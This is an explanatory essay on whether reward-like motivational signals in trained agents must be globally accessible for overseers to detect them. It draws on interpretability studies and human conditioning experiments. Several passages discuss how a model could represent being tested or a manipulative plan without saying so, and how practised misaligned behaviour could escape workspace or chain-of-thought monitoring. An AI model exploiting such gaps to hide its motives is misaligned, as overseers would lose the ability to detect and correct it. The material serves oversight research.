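# Must Learned Motivational Signals in Trained Agents Be Globally Accessible for Oversight?

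## What is a motivational signal, and what does globally accessible mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action, the training process gives the outcome a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers now train large language models this way after an earlier stage of learning from text. A trained agent favours some actions or outcomes over others, and a motivational signal is an internal state that makes it do so.

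A state is globally accessible when many later computations can use it, including those that produce verbal reports. A local signal also affects behaviour, but only through particular circuits. In people, the contrast is roughly between a thought they can talk about and the constant small adjustments that keep them upright. The question is whether a motivational signal must be globally accessible to guide a decision and, if not, whether the agent's supervisors can find it.

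Overseers usually start with what the agent writes, which includes its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the problem with relying on this text alone. A model might internally represent that it is being tested, or represent a manipulative plan, without either appearing in its output. If every signal that influences behaviour had to pass through one common, readable form, overseers could monitor that form. If some signals bypass it, overseers could monitor it carefully and still miss an important signal.

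### Four things people call reward

Writers on trained agents use the word "reward" for at least four things, and arguments tend to slide from one to another.

The training reward is the number that the training process assigns to an outcome. For a maths problem, it might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training process uses the reward to change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward itself.

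A value estimate is an agent's internal prediction of how much reward will follow from the present state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of a language model's unfinished answer as the expected final reward. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that point.

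The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in predicted reward from one step to the next. The standard formula is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate before the step, $V(s_{t+1})$ the estimate after it, $r_{t+1}$ any reward that arrives in between, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks more distant rewards. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a model that starts a problem with a value estimate of 0.4. It finds a useful substitution and the estimate goes to 0.7, so the TD error is +0.3. It drops a minus sign and the estimate falls to 0.2, an error of −0.5. Then it catches the slip, the answer comes out right, the reward of 1 arrives with nothing further to predict, and the last error is +0.8. The three errors sum to 0.6, the gap between the reward and the opening estimate. A model that had been certain of success throughout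 would have earned the same reward with TD errors of zero. So the TD error measures surprise, for better or worse, and a large reward need not produce any.

A learned goal or preference is closer to what people have in mind when they ask what an agent wants. It can be defined by its function, as de Font Reaulx does for what he calls basic value, a single quantity that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. The person hasn't eaten anything or received any new reward, so inference alone has changed the value. This kind of definition also doesn't depend on whether the thing wanted is good, or even exists. De Font Reaulx imagines a man who optimises for holiness, whose psychology we could explain completely even if there were no such property.

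Much of the field has treated goals and rewards as nearly interchangeable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis as one of the dogmas. It holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal. They would drop the other two dogmas but only want a more nuanced approach to this one. Even if the reward hypothesis is correct, it is a claim about how to describe goals, and it does not imply that a network trained on a reward function will have that function as its goal.

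### What one reward leaves behind

A very small learner makes the gap visible. In a two-armed bandit, an agent chooses between two slot-machine levers, A and B. The agent here consists of two numbers called logits, $H_A$ and $H_B$, and it picks A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{H_A}}{e^{H_A} + e^{H_B}}$$

Both logits start at 0, so each lever has probability 0.5. The agent pulls A and earns a reward of 1. The learning rule subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from the reward and uses a learning rate of 0.5. It changes the chosen lever's logit by learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − that lever's probability), which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It changes the other lever's logit by −learning rate × (reward − baseline) × that lever's probability, which is −0.125. The probability of A rises to $1/(1 + e^{-0.25})$, or about 0.56.

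The agent now favours A, and the gap of 0.25 between its logits counts as a motivational signal. But the agent doesn't store the reward. If it had pulled B first and earned 0, the reward would have been 0.5 below the baseline, B's logit would have fallen by 0.125, A's would have risen by 0.125, and the agent would have ended in exactly the same state. Nobody could tell from the two logits which of these had happened. The logits aren't predictions of payoff either, because adding 1,000 to both changes no probability. Another agent might store an estimated payoff for each lever and favour the lever with the larger estimate. It could pull A just as often, but it would contain value estimates, whereas this agent has only a preference.

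*Reward is not the optimization target* argues from this sort of mechanism that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding an agent for picking up litter, for example, strengthens whatever computations recognised the litter, sought it out and put it away. The essay concludes that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how good they are), and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The bandit supports the first conclusion but can't settle the second, because two logits can't represent a concept of reward and a large network can. Training could lead a large network to pursue a high score, and whether it does so in a given model is an empirical question.

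In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a network in model-free training, where the agent learns from outcomes without a model of its environment. The reward arrives after the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output, so it changes the weights but doesn't affect how the network processed that input. Butlin is asking which AI states could count as feeling good or bad, but this point about timing holds whatever the answer. He gives algorithm distillation as an exception. In this technique, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) receives past rewards, observations and actions as input and can link them, so the reward does become something inside the agent.

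### Actor-critic training

The bandit's baseline of 0.5 was already a crude value estimate. Actor-critic training replaces it with a learned one. The actor is the part of the system that selects actions. The critic is the part that estimates value. At each step the actor acts, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the critic's estimates before and after the step yield a TD error. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely in that kind of situation, and a negative error makes it less likely:

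$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the actor's weights, $\alpha$ for the learning rate, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the actor gives to the action it took. The gradient points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The same error also corrects the critic by moving its earlier estimate towards what followed.

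At deployment, the actor can choose actions without using the critic, and developers may remove it. A value estimate can therefore have shaped all of an agent's preferences without affecting its current choices, much as deleting the bandit's baseline would leave the 56% preference for A intact. Other designs still use value estimates after training. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, a value network evaluates future positions during play, and its evaluations affect which moves the program is likely to make. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a value for each available action. As Butlin notes, those outputs come at the end of the evaluation and feed no further processing, so they look more like motivation than like a judgement that other computations could use.

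Dropping the critic doesn't guarantee that all information about value leaves with it. Where actor and critic share layers, the shared layers stay. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some overlap. Xu and colleagues point to an idealised setting in which the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

with $Q^*$ the value of taking an action, $V^*$ the value of the state and $\tau$ a temperature that sets how random the choices are. In that setting the action probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another, although they leave open whether the whole situation is promising or hopeless. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation for looking inside language models, not as proof that value estimates must be there. They then look, and report small groups of "value neurons" from which a probe can predict success.

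### Five grades of access

Finding a signal inside a network can mean several things, and it helps to grade them.

| Grade | What has to hold | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The internal state varies with the signal | Sometimes only an understanding of how the network computes it |
| Decodable | An outsider can read the signal from the state | A probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on internal states, predicts it on new cases |
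| Causally used | Changing the state changes what the agent does | Ablation (removing the state) or a swap (replacing it with another) alters behaviour |
| Globally accessible | Many different later computations can use the state, including those that produce reports | The same swap alters the answers to many kinds of question |
| Reported | The agent puts the signal into words | The agent's output |

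In real models, a state can meet a higher grade in the table without meeting the lower ones. The clearest examples in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* involve ordinary facts rather than motives, which makes them easier to check. The paper reads internal states with the Jacobian lens, a method that identifies the words a state would make the model more likely to say, on average across contexts.

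In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens returns mostly noise. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may encode such content in a form the lens can't decode. The noise alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Information can also be decodable from a representation that the model isn't using for the task at hand. When Claude reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the lens whatever the task. The researchers swapped the internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model plainly uses information about the language to continue the text, but not through the representation the lens found. Whether a representation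 is used therefore depends on the task, and even a probe that reads a quantity perfectly may be reading a copy that the behaviour in question doesn't depend on.

The opposite case is more worrying for an overseer. Claude can continue a text of fixed line width and break its lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters. No numbers appear in the lens during this task, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks. When the model is asked how long the line is, numbers appear in the lens and it answers 46, and the same swap changes the answer to 65. So the count affects line breaks as a local signal, and the model converts it to a widely usable form when a question requires it. Information that the model could convert on demand is not yet in a form that many computations can use, and an overseer who never asks the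 question may never see it.

A model may not mention a state even when that state is fully available to it. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence without mentioning fruit, although "orange" was at the top of the lens readings. A model may also report a state it does not have. Language models sometimes describe experiences of their own, and the researchers find it hard to tell whether these descriptions rest on a meaningful internal state or are confabulation. A model's statement that it prefers A is therefore not proof that it does.

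Ablation results can also be ambiguous. Deleting part of a network can disrupt a behaviour because that part carried the signal, or because the network no longer works properly without it. When Xu and colleagues zeroed their value neurons, reasoning got much worse, but they call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected neurons may simply be ones with large activations. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the bandit, whose logit gap is encoded, decodable and causally used. The agent only chooses a lever, so it has no other computations that could access the gap.

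### Why a shared stream is not equal access

The architecture of language models seems at first to make everything inside them globally accessible. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its results to it. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than the current token, and by the last layer it contains what the model needs to predict the next token. Attention can move information from one position to all later ones. So if a motivational signal is in the residual stream, every later layer has access to it.

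A signal can be available to every later component without affecting all of them. Each layer reads the stream through weights that respond strongly to some directions in the vector and barely to others. If the stream held only two numbers, (3, 5), and a later component multiplied the first by 1 and the second by 0, that component would compute the same result whether the second number was 5 or 500. Another component, with different weights, might use only the second number. In a real network, thousands of directions share the stream, and a signal along one of them may affect only a single circuit several layers later.

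*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the difference. The researchers computed how strongly the next MLP block (the part of a layer that transforms information at one position) responds to a given direction in the stream, on a scale where a random direction scores 1. The output directions of single neurons in the preceding layer scored about 1 throughout, while directions that the Jacobian lens associates with words the model could say rose to about 10 in the middle layers. The difference is large, but the measure is approximate because the researchers tested each direction on its own, and a block's response can depend on what else the stream holds.

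The study takes its title from a comparison with global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that run in parallel, largely in isolation and outside conscious access. A representation becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete for entry. Those that enter become available for report, deliberate reasoning and whatever the current task requires. "Conscious" here means available for use, which is separate from the disputed question of subjective experience. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, and a transformer fits it only in part. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and within a forward pass information moves up through the layers without the recurrent loops that the theory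 relies on in the brain. The study borrows the idea of a small, privileged set of contents and attempts to capture it with the J-space, the part of the model's internal state that a few Jacobian-lens directions can reconstruct.

### Two claims in one "must"

Someone who holds that motivational signals must be globally accessible could be making a claim about agents or a claim about overseers.

The claim that a signal must become globally accessible before it can guide a decision is not true of every possible agent. The bandit chooses using the gap between two numbers, and it has no workspace for that gap to enter. The claim could still hold for systems that have something like a workspace, and perhaps only for some of their decisions, such as those that combine several considerations in a way the system never practiced in training. The line-break count shows that a local signal can govern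 a routine act in a language model, but not that one could support a plan.

Whether overseers can detect a signal that is not globally accessible depends on their instruments. An overseer who reads only the output needs the agent to report the signal truthfully. A probe could find any decodable signal, even a purely local one, but somebody first has to decide which quantity to train the probe to read. That is easy for the probability of a correct answer, because answers can be scored, and much harder for a preference that nobody suspects. A tool that reads the workspace can reveal concepts no one thought to look for, but only those that enter the workspace.

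If motivational signals had to be globally accessible in order to act, overseers who could read the workspace well enough would be able to detect them all. If local signals can act, detecting them is a separate problem, and its difficulty may depend on how well practised the behaviour is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that all strategic or misaligned processing passes through the J-space. It says that sufficiently automatic computations can run outside it, and that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might too.

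## Can motives guide human choices without conscious access?

The idea that a signal must be broadcast before it can guide a decision comes from the study of people. In global workspace theory, conscious access is the human form of global accessibility, and psychologists usually test for it by asking people what they saw or felt. To test whether guiding a decision requires conscious access, they hide information about a reward, confirm that people can't report it, and see whether behaviour changes anyway.

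### Gripping harder for an unseen coin

Pessiglione (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, scanned the brains of 18 people as they did a task with a handgrip. On each trial, a picture of a £1 or 1p coin appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds between two "mask" images, which make a brief picture hard to see. People then squeezed the grip, believing that a harder squeeze would earn a larger share of the coin.

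When the coins were shown for 100 milliseconds, participants saw them and squeezed harder for the pound. They also squeezed harder for the pound at 50 and 17 milliseconds, though they reported seeing almost nothing. The ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that seems to help turn expected reward into effort, responded more to the pound at 100 and 50 milliseconds. It showed no significant difference at 17 milliseconds, so the brain data don't explain the stronger grip when the coins were hardest to see.

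A second task checked whether people knew more than they reported. They had to name the coin on every trial, guessing if necessary. At 17 milliseconds all 18 people performed at chance level, but at 50 milliseconds only 6 did. Pessiglione pooled these 24 cases and found that grip force was still higher for the pound. The check was fairly coarse, though, because each person made only 60 guesses at each duration. On a standard test, a person would need about 38 correct guesses, or 63%, to be distinguished from chance, so someone who could really tell the coins apart 55% of the time would usually pass as guessing. The average over the 24 cases was 51%, which makes it unlikely that people could tell the coins apart much better than chance, but doesn't exclude a slight ability to do so.

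Even at face value, the experiment shows a narrow kind of influence. People knew they were playing for money and had been told to squeeze every time. The unseen coin changed how hard they squeezed, but they had already decided to squeeze.

### Choosing by an unseen symbol

A year later, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested choice itself in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. Instrumental conditioning means learning from rewards and punishments which action to take. Twenty people saw masked abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds and chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after a third. Random choices would have earned nothing on average, but participants finished £7.50 ahead, and by the end they chose correctly 63% of the time.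 When asked whether two masked symbols were the same or different, they were right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

The researchers also fitted a learning rule to the choices. The rule keeps a value for each symbol and adjusts it in proportion to the TD error, here the outcome minus the expected value. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward learning, tracked the values and the errors. If the result is right, people's brains held value estimates for symbols they had never knowingly seen, and those estimates biased their choices.

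The effect was weak, however. Pessiglione and colleagues note that people would learn visible symbols in a trial or two. They also excluded two participants who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts, which suggests that even a partial glimpse greatly improves performance in this task.

Later attempts to reproduce this unconscious learning have mostly failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, ran a more sensitive version of the same task, then another that hid the symbols differently, shortened the gap between symbol and outcome, and replaced money with a reward that people enjoy directly. Both experiments gave evidence that no unconscious learning took place. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, set out to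 repeat the 2008 design as a registered replication, in which researchers commit to their plan before collecting data. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as failed.

The most informative of these experiments tested whether people could use what they had already learned consciously. In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) had people learn to approach one symbol and avoid another, once with the symbols in plain view and once with them masked. The researchers scored the choices with d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart, with 0 meaning not at all. People scored 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. When the researchers then masked the symbols that people had just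 learned in plain view, the score dropped to −0.26, which was not significantly different from zero. People who had learned which symbol to approach could not act on that knowledge when they couldn't see the symbol.

A score near zero could result from too little data, so Skora and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. For masked learning, the data were about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if they had learned about as well as people do with symbols that are just visible. The effect in the 2008 study corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.7, and the conclusion held for assumed effects as small as 0.32. Skora and colleagues could still have missed a smaller effect.

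Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found no evidence that habits guided people's choices when they could not consciously see the cues. Habits had seemed a better candidate for unconscious control because they are supposed to run from stimulus to response without much thought. The researchers trained people for 400 trials to take or pass up ice creams signalled by symbols, then changed which ice creams were worth having. When the 75 people in the final analysis could see the symbols, they did worse wherever the new values conflicted with their habits, which showed that the habits had formed. When the researchers masked the symbols, accuracy was no better than chance and people showed no bias towards the habitual response.

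### What survives the dispute over awareness

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as awareness. The 2008 experiment encouraged people to follow their intuition. In the 2024 study, Skora and colleagues treated even a hunch about the symbol as conscious experience. After each trial, people judged whether the symbol was symmetrical, and the researchers dropped every masked trial on which someone was right and had any confidence, 17% of the total. This seems fair if the question is about access, since a person can report a hunch without knowing where it came from. But the rule drops confident judgements only when they are right. Only one symbol in each pair was symmetrical, so people were probably most likely to choose well on the dropped trials. Excluding those trials could lower the scores and hide a small effect.

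Looser tests can miss awareness that is present. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* pooled awareness tests from studies of contextual cuing, a task that many psychologists take to show learning without awareness. Across studies, people scored above chance on the awareness tests by about 0.31 standard deviations. Small studies can easily miss an effect of that size and then report that participants were unaware.

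Some evidence still favours unconscious influence. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a registered study at several sites, found signs that people can hold unseen information in working memory, although they did so better when they were more sensitive to the stimuli. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of animal sentience, describes work by Ziauddeen and colleagues in which unseen pictures of pizza or pie altered how people responded after they had eaten their fill of a food. This looks like more than a fixed reflex, because the influence depended on what the person currently wanted. But these people were following instructions rather than making a response they had learned from scratch.

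The experiments make it plausible that an unseen incentive can adjust the effort people put into something they are already set to do. There is only poor evidence that it can teach them a new choice or guide them between two learned ones. In other experiments, unseen "don't go" signals slowed or blocked a default response. Skora and colleagues suggest that this kind of stopping may work without awareness while an active choice does not.

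These experiments are more basically limited as evidence about motives because they hide only the cue, and people remain fully aware that they want money or ice cream. A brief, masked symbol may never activate the brain regions that store its value. Skora and colleagues think this is more likely than the value becoming active but failing to guide the choice, because an active value should leave other traces. They cite the lack of such traces in earlier work. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, for example, people's hearts slowed after wrong choices when they could see the symbols, but feedback made no such difference when they couldn't. If the value never became active, the failed experiments provide little evidence about whether an active value has to be reportable.

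A better test would leave the options in plain view, rather than hiding the cue, and look for a preference that people can't report. Cochrane's *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system* describes such an experiment by Fischman and Foltin, in which people addicted to cocaine had two intravenous drips, one with cocaine and one with saline. At very low doses, they said they could feel no difference, yet they chose the cocaine drip more often. This is a single experiment, and it relies on people's own reports of what they felt.

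### Where a motive could act

One way an active value signal could influence a decision is as part of what gets broadcast. Someone thinking about moving to another city feels dread, which they can then mention, question and weigh alongside the rent and the new job. On this view, the workspace is where a person combines value with everything else. The results with masked symbols fit this view reasonably well, because choosing an action means connecting a stimulus, its remembered value and a response, which are handled by brain regions far from one another. Skora and colleagues suggest that conscious access makes those connections possible.

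In a related proposal, Butlin suggests that valenced experiences, which feel good or bad, motivate a response to something, such as a stone in your shoe, but serve as inputs to further cognition instead of causing actions directly. He contrasts them with a case where past conditioning makes you turn left at a junction without evaluating anything as good or bad. Butlin puts a question mark after the condition about further cognition, and that condition is only about which states count as valenced experiences. Even if he is right, other motivational states could still drive behaviour directly, as conditioning does at the junction.

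Cochrane gives motivation an earlier role, selecting what gets broadcast. Hunger, fear, curiosity and many other systems compete to control what a person does and attends to. In his account, content must win motivational priority before attention can trigger its broadcast to capacities such as speech and memory. A soldier wounded in battle may feel no pain for several minutes because fear of being killed takes priority, even though the system that monitors the injury is active throughout.

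Cochrane thinks that the selector is sometimes conscious. He argues that affect, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience, marks how urgently a system needs attention and is enough for consciousness. But he allows that mild affective states can stay unconscious, and that motivation can direct attention without any affect, as when someone gazes calmly out of a window. So even in a theory that ties affect closely to consciousness, signals that people don't feel do some of the selecting.

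Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, describes valence as a common currency that makes unlike things comparable. To choose between a beach holiday and a walking holiday, you imagine each, respond to it, and generally pick the one with the higher overall valence, unless it conflicts with an existing goal. Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be the better term, because the brain handles good and bad largely through separate networks. Many cognitive scientists accept that valence plays this role in intuitive decisions. Carruthers has argued elsewhere that it also underlies decisions people reason through in words.

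In Carruthers's account, valence also drives learning, and he holds that people can learn from valenced stimuli without being conscious of them. Greenwald and De Houwer's *Unconscious Conditioning* gives some support for a simple case. People classified familiar words more accurately after strings of consonants that most of them couldn't see, when those strings had consistently preceded words of the same category. Learning such an association between two stimuli is much easier than learning which action is rewarded. Valence also affects which perceptions attract attention and become conscious. Carruthers points out that valence itself therefore need not be conscious, since the valence attached to an unconscious state can make that state conscious.

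Carruthers also describes a route to action that doesn't go through valence. When you meet a bear, your brain appraises it as dangerous, and that appraisal separately produces a bad feeling and a plan to run. The feeling can strengthen the plan by drawing your attention to the bear, but the plan doesn't depend on it. So even if valence were always available to report, it would not explain all motivated behaviour.

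Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, proposes a model in which a learned value signal scores thoughts. One part of the brain produces a thought, such as "I'll get up and make tea", and another part scores it. If the score is high enough, the thought persists, and if it is a plan for right now, the person acts on it. If the score is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another. The scorer resembles the critic in actor-critic training, except that it always takes part in the decision.

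### Controlling the broadcast without being broadcast

These accounts can all be partly true, and Carruthers already gives valence more than one role. The selector and the grader, however, illustrate how a signal can control what is broadcast without being broadcast itself. Suppose a noise downstairs and tomorrow's meeting compete for the workspace, and the brain gives the noise a priority of 7 and the meeting a priority of 4. The noise enters the workspace, so you can now talk about it, remember it and decide to investigate. The brain selected the noise by comparing the two priorities, but neither priority has to enter the workspace.

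Someone who could read the workspace perfectly would find the noise there. They would know that something had ranked it above the meeting, but not whether that was fear of burglars or hope that a friend had come home early. They might work out the ranking by seeing which thoughts keep winning over many such contests, but a single reading wouldn't be enough. If the person acts on the first thought that wins, there may be only one reading to go on.

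### Why the results don't carry over to networks

The human evidence can't show whether an artificial network needs globally accessible motives. Masking makes a stimulus faint and brief, so the failures may reflect how little a faint signal can do in a brain. A network receives its whole input at full strength, and a local signal inside it can be as strong as any other. Skora and colleagues also explain their results partly through long-range feedback between brain regions, which a transformer doesn't have within a single forward pass. The positive results, in which people squeeze harder for a coin they can't see, also aren't evidence that a language model has motives it can't report.

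Access is also measured differently. Psychologists rely on what people say because people can usually describe what they have just seen. A language model's self-descriptions are weaker evidence, because it learned to talk about seeing and wanting from text that people wrote. But researchers can swap or ablate a value signal inside a network while keeping the input the same, which none of these experiments did with a person.

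## Where do reward-like signals sit in trained networks?

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on several trained networks, looking for internal states that resemble a value estimate, a goal or an emotion. They have found candidates in language models and game-playing agents, but the evidence that the networks use these states varies a lot in quality.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

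Xu and colleagues searched fairly small open language models for value estimates and TD errors. They call each number in a layer's residual stream vector a neuron. Their "value neurons" are the few that a probe relies on most to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

The probe is a small two-layer network that takes the vector from one layer and outputs a predicted reward. Xu and colleagues could have trained it directly on whether each answer turned out right, but a probe trained that way can lean on fixed features of the question. They used TD learning instead. The probe makes a prediction at every token, and training pushes each prediction towards agreement with the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual reward. For each answer, training minimises

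$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big)^2+\big(r-V(s_T)\big)^2$$

where $V$ is the probe's prediction, $s_T$ is the state at the end of the answer, $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is very slightly below 1. Suppose a correct answer had only three prediction points, and the probe output 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Ignoring the discount, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and their squares sum to 0.11. A probe that stayed at 0.5 throughout would do worse, at 0.25, because the whole correction would come at the end.

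Xu and colleagues then prune the probe's input. For each number in the vector, they add up the absolute sizes of the weights that carry it into the probe, and they remove the numbers with the smallest totals. They test the pruned probe on questions the model hasn't started to answer, and measure its AUC, the chance that it ranks a question the model will get right above one the model will get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC hardly falls even when they remove 99% of the vector, so the remaining 1% is enough to make the prediction. The removed 99% may contain the same information, since the test only shows that the probe can do without it.

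The predictions are useful but modest, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. The models' ratings of their own confidence gave 0.52, and question length alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues report the level of pruning that worked best. Before a model has written anything, its value estimate can't be much more than a judgement of how hard the question is. At the end of the answer, when the vector can reflect all of the reasoning, the AUC is mostly above 0.8. The comparison with stated confidence matters most for oversight, because the models' internal states contained information about likely failure that was mostly missing from their stated confidence.

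"Dopamine neurons" are named after brain cells whose firing tracks reward prediction errors, though Xu and colleagues mean the name only as an analogy of function. To find such neurons in a model, they split each answer into paragraphs and have the model complete the answer many times from the end of each one. The value at that point is the share of completions that are correct. If 4 in 10 are correct before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the paragraph's TD error is about +0.4. A second probe learns to predict these errors from the model's activations, averaged over each paragraph, and the same pruning picks out the few activations needed for the prediction.

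In the examples they show, one such number, the 1517th in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is much looser. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Using the probe to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step still raised average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of maths problems, to 72.3%, from 66.1% for choosing at random. Because the researchers used the signal to make these choices, the result doesn't show that the model uses it when it reasons alone.

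### What deleting the value neurons did

To test whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo relies on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model was trained by reinforcement learning and normally scores 75.2% on MATH500. For comparison, they zeroed the same proportion of the layer's neurons, chosen at random, by how much a similar probe relied on them to predict the next token, or by Wanda, a method for estimating which parts of a network matter most.

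| Layer | Value neurons deleted | Random | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

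The damage doesn't prove that the deletion removed a value signal. Maths problems take many steps and factual questions take few, so a general disturbance would also hurt maths more. Suppose the deletion has nothing to do with value but adds a 1% chance, at every step, of an error that ruins the answer. A one-step answer would avoid such an error 99% of the time, and a 100-step answer only 37% of the time. Xu and colleagues also ran the factual test only in layer 2, where the damage to maths was smallest. A model that scores 1.2% after a deletion in layer 5 may no longer be able to write sensible text at all, and a factual test in that layer would have helped to check this.

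It's also not obvious why losing an estimate of success should ruin a language model's algebra, since an actor can keep acting without its critic. The model might use the estimate to reason, perhaps to decide when to abandon an approach. Or the deleted numbers might carry both value information and other information that reasoning depends on.

Xu and colleagues also question whether the selection is stable, since a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might pick out different neurons. Their other doubt is that some of these neurons may simply have large activations. They partly checked this by deleting several kinds of component in layer 2 that are already known for outsized values or effects. The most harmful of these deletions cut MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, far less damage than deleting the value neurons did. Large activations alone are therefore unlikely to explain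 the damage in layer 2, but Xu and colleagues didn't report the same check for layer 5, where the collapse was worst.

A more telling experiment would turn the value signal up or down without damaging the network. If the model gave up early on easy problems when the signal was low, or persisted with a hopeless approach when it was high, that would suggest the signal acts as a value estimate. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of targeted steering as a natural next step.

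They found that the signal probably predates reinforcement learning. They selected the top 1% of neurons in the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and in two versions that different teams had trained further on rewards. Roughly 44% of the base model's selected neurons were also selected in each version, against 1% expected by chance. A model that has only learned to predict text may therefore already register whether a solution is going well. But the overlap doesn't settle the doubt about large values, because a base model and the versions trained from it could also have large values in the same places.

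### A goal that researchers could move

Agents that play simple games are easier to test because observers can see what they are trying to reach. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, as if it had learned both goals.

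In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two goals diverged, three measures of distance predicted which goal the network would pursue with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to pursue the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path to it.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. While the network was solving one maze, they replaced the values of these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour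 mainly through the cheese location they represent, and more weakly through other things.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by hand. They set one number in one channel to a large positive value, leaving the other 32,767 numbers at that point in the network unchanged, and the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The network was easier to steer to places near its usual route to the top-right corner than to places far from it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find.

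This is a stronger causal result than the value-neuron deletions, because the edit made the network do something specific and competent rather than fail. It is less clear that the edited channels contain a motive. They represent where the cheese is, but the network goes there because of how later layers respond to that location, and the edit left those layers alone.

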